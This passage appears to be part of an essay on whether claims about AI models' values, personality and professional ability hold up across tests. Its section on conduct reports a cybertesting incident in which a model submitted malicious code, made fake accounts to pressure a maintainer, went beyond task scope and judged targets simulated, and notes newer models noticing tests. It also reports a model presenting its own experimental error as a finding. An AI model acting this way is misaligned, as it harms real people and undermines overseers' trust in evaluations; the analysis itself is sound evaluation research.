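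People's survey answers also depend on wording. Röttger and colleagues consider the instability of models "clearly much more extreme", but they did not test their variations on people, so their study cannot show how large the difference is. They recommend local claims about a particular use, such as "this model usually argues against higher taxes when it writes blog posts", over global claims about a model's values, such as "this model is right-wing".

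Other researchers have kept using the questionnaire. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that fixed choices miss much of what a free answer would show, but uses the test as a consistent basis for comparing models on a large scale. To support this choice, it cites a 2024 study by Rozado, in which models' political biases kept the same direction across several questionnaires. It also limits its conclusions to positions on the Political Compass Test.

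Rozado's finding only partly answers the objection. If the other questionnaires also offered fixed choices, their agreement could come from the shared format, as Campbell and Fiske warned. Still, the two papers conflict less than they seem to. In the 2024 experiment, the models' broad direction on forced-choice tests stayed the same under every rewording, but their exact position and their views on single issues often changed. Another questionnaire can't show whether that direction also holds when a model writes for a user.

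All ten models in that experiment date from 2023. Röttger and colleagues thought it plausible that more thorough training would make later models more stable, so their figures do not show how unstable current models are.

### Personality questionnaires and behaviour

People answering a personality questionnaire usually describe themselves, rather than giving opinions as they would on a political questionnaire. Someone who agrees with "I am good at resisting temptation" is in effect predicting their own behaviour. An evaluator can test that prediction by giving them a task that involves temptation.

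*The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports a mismatch between how language models describe themselves and how they behave. As with medical exams, the evidence that supports personality questionnaires for people may not hold for models. A model learns from text how people describe themselves, and its developers usually train it to sound considerate. It could therefore describe itself consistently across several questionnaires without tending to act that way.

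A mismatch between self-report and conduct doesn't automatically show that an AI system lacks the trait it reports. Psychologists have argued about this problem in people since at least 1968, when Walter Mischel pointed out in *Personality and Assessment* that personality scores rarely correlated above about 0.3 with behaviour in a particular situation. Defenders of traits, notably Seymour Epstein, replied that a single act is an unreliable measure and that behaviour is much more consistent when averaged over many occasions.

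The Spearman–Brown formula shows how much averaging can matter. Suppose that models' acts on any two occasions correlate at only 0.2. An average over 20 occasions would then have a reliability of

(20 × 0.2) / (1 + 19 × 0.2) = 0.83.

A questionnaire that correlates at 0.3 with a single act would correlate at about 0.61 with that average. So a weak correlation between a questionnaire and one behavioural task is compatible with a real trait. But this reasoning applies only if the 20 occasions are different, because running the same prompt 20 times would mostly show how the model responds to that prompt.

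Mischel later argued, with Yuichi Shoda, that each person's behavior varies across situations in a stable pattern. One child may be aggressive when adults give warnings but not when other children tease, and another may show the opposite pattern. Both children could have the same average level of aggression, so the average would miss what is stable about each.

An evaluator can test a claim about a model's values or personality in several situations, using many versions of each. Suppose a model describes itself as patient. It stays calm in 95% of conversations with rude users but gives up early in 90% of tasks with a slow tool. The general claim that it is patient fails, but two narrower claims hold, that it is usually patient with rude users and usually impatient with slow tools. If the model instead stayed calm in about half of the conversations with rude users, depending only on small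 changes in wording, the claim about rude users would fail too.

In the political experiment, the models expressed the same opinion on some propositions however the researchers phrased the prompt, while on others prompting looked more like drawing an opinion at random from a range. Röttger and colleagues relate this to a view of dialogue systems as role-players that can produce many characters, none of which is the model's own. They note that developers also train models towards certain default positions, so testing for those defaults still makes sense.

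Someone who defends a claim by saying "it depends on the situation" can explain away any result, unless they name the relevant feature of the situation in advance. An appeal to competence can also be used to explain away any result.

### Stated judgement and conduct

Averaging is less useful when a single act can do serious harm. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had acted against real people during a cybersecurity test. The model had submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) states in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that no real-world harm resulted.

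The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic builds into its generally released models were off. Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% interval from about 11% to 35% if the runs were independent). Because the runs covered only one kind of task, without the usual safeguards, this rate does not estimate how often the model would exceed a task's intended scope in ordinary use.

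The institute then replayed the scenario in simulation, which let the investigators compare how the model judged the attack with what it did. When they asked about the attack separately, the model often said it would be harmful. But it attacked no less often when told that the target was a real, unrelated person.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for this conclusion. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5, but the investigators found similar results in models from other developers.

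In these results, the claim that the model can recognise the attack as harmful holds up fairly well, because the model often gave that answer. But the claim that it avoids acts it recognises as harmful fails when the test changes from a question to a task. This failure is more serious than a changed answer on the Political Compass Test, because the claim is about conduct.

The mismatch has at least two possible explanations. The model may not have believed that the target was real, or it may have believed it and given more weight to finishing the task. Its stated reasoning supports the first explanation, but if the justifications were invalid, they may not have caused the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such justifications could make models harder to monitor.

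In July the model attacked real targets. A defender could argue that it avoids harm except when it believes the people are simulated, but a disposition that depends on the situation in this way protects people only if the model can tell real targets from simulated ones.

The same ambiguity affects good results. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the institute's replay, but they also stated more often that they were being tested. They may have become more restrained or better at noticing tests. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat undesired behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. By similar logic, restraint is weaker evidence when the model has mentioned a test, since it may not extend to situations the model takes to be real.

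### Professional work

Claims about professional work are again about an ability, but there is no single correct answer to check a report or chart against. The research organisation Epoch AI therefore tested models on its own work and held them to the same standard as its employees.

*The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that six models each received 11 tasks in the October 2026 round. The tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The score was the share of rubric items that the work met, and 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% each. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

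The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgement. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' capabilities. One such mistake can spoil a report that meets most of its rubric, so meeting 65% of the items doesn't make a report 65% as valuable as one that meets them all.

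In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six recent models. Epoch again graded the results by hand. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more. The two roughly tie at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, so a buyer who relied on the index would have expected similar work from both.

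Models that tie overall can have opposite strengths. For the previous versions, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* lists GPT-6 Astra at 166 on the index and Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 to 164. The index figures are also approximate. Mantell and Stewart list Fable 5.1 at 166, two points above Lee's figure.

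The certainty of the 17-point difference depends heavily on the number of tasks. If there were 11, as in October, and Fable's lead varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% interval for its average lead would extend about 17 points in either direction and barely exclude a tie.

The 17-point difference between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also depends on the scoring rule. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, so both would score zero under an all-or-nothing rule. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre, so a claim that a model is "as good as a professional" needs to specify which professional.

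The selection of tasks also works against the models. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the October evaluation because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping solved tasks keeps a test useful for tracking progress, but it means that "the models failed every task" understates how much of Epoch's work they can do.

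In the November research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, much as model judges often favour their own answers. This bias is a reason to have people grade such work. A model that cannot recognise when a human version is better will also have trouble improving its own draft.

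Epoch's tasks come from one research organisation, and other sets of tasks give different results. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance. They chose fields where they expect the strongest models to be most valuable, and left out others such as government and real estate. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall, despite calling it bad at software engineering. Both rankings can be right about their own tasks, but because the leader changes with the choice of tasks, the claim that one of these models is better at "professional work" in general is fragile.

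The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on freelance projects such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. The best score was 2.5% when the benchmark came out. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The newer models also ran with better supporting software, so the models may not account for the whole rise.

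Fable 5's 15.8% is a share of whole projects and Fable 5.1's 65% at Epoch is a share of rubric items, so the two results do not conflict. A model could meet 65% of the rubric items on every project and still complete no project to a client's satisfaction.

Even a high score on benchmarks of professional work would leave some of what the work requires untested. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two similar benchmarks. They expect AI systems that improve on these benchmarks to become more useful in practice, but consider the tasks too well defined and self-contained to show that AI could take over a whole profession. Employees often have to work out what the task is, which a benchmark normally specifies in advance.

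### When the construct itself is contested

Research on language understanding has a related problem, although its tests have answer keys. Coreference occurs when two or more expressions refer to the same thing. In "Robert woke up at 9 a.m. before he went to school", a reader must recognise that "he" is Robert. Researchers have used coreference to test language understanding since at least the 1960s.

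Porada's doctoral thesis at McGill University, *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2025), found that coreference benchmarks use competing definitions of coreference. For example, in the general statement "Lions live in groups, and they hunt together", "they" refers to lions as a kind rather than to particular animals. One benchmark's guidelines may count this as coreference and another's may not, so the same output can be correct on one benchmark and wrong on the other.

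The benchmarks also rank models differently. In medicine, a changed ranking could mean that one test measures medical knowledge badly, but here both tests may accurately measure different things that are both called coreference. So an evaluator has to check whether the second test uses the same definition before calling a claim about coreference fragile. If it doesn't, a system with the claimed ability could do worse on the second test, and the first condition for fragility isn't met.

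Different definitions do not explain every failure. Porada found that language models beat earlier systems on standard benchmarks, at least for certain kinds of text and coreference, but often failed to generalise as a person would when the context changed slightly. *Solving the Challenge Set without Solving the Task*, one of the papers behind the thesis, concerns Winograd schemas, sentences whose pronouns a reader can resolve only with some knowledge of the world. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", for example, "it" has to be the trophy. A system that can handle such hard cases may not be able to handle ordinary pronouns, so that ability has to be tested separately.

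Porada also tested whether models judge the plausibility of events consistently, since resolving a pronoun often depends on which reading is more plausible. A model that considers it plausible that a child likes marmalade should also consider it plausible that a person likes a food. The systems gave inconsistent judgements across specific and general terms like these. This evidence doesn't depend on any definition of coreference, because the model's judgements conflict with each other rather than with an answer key. But the experiments first appeared in 2021 and used RoBERTa, a small model by today's standards, so they are better evidence for the method than for the abilities of current systems.
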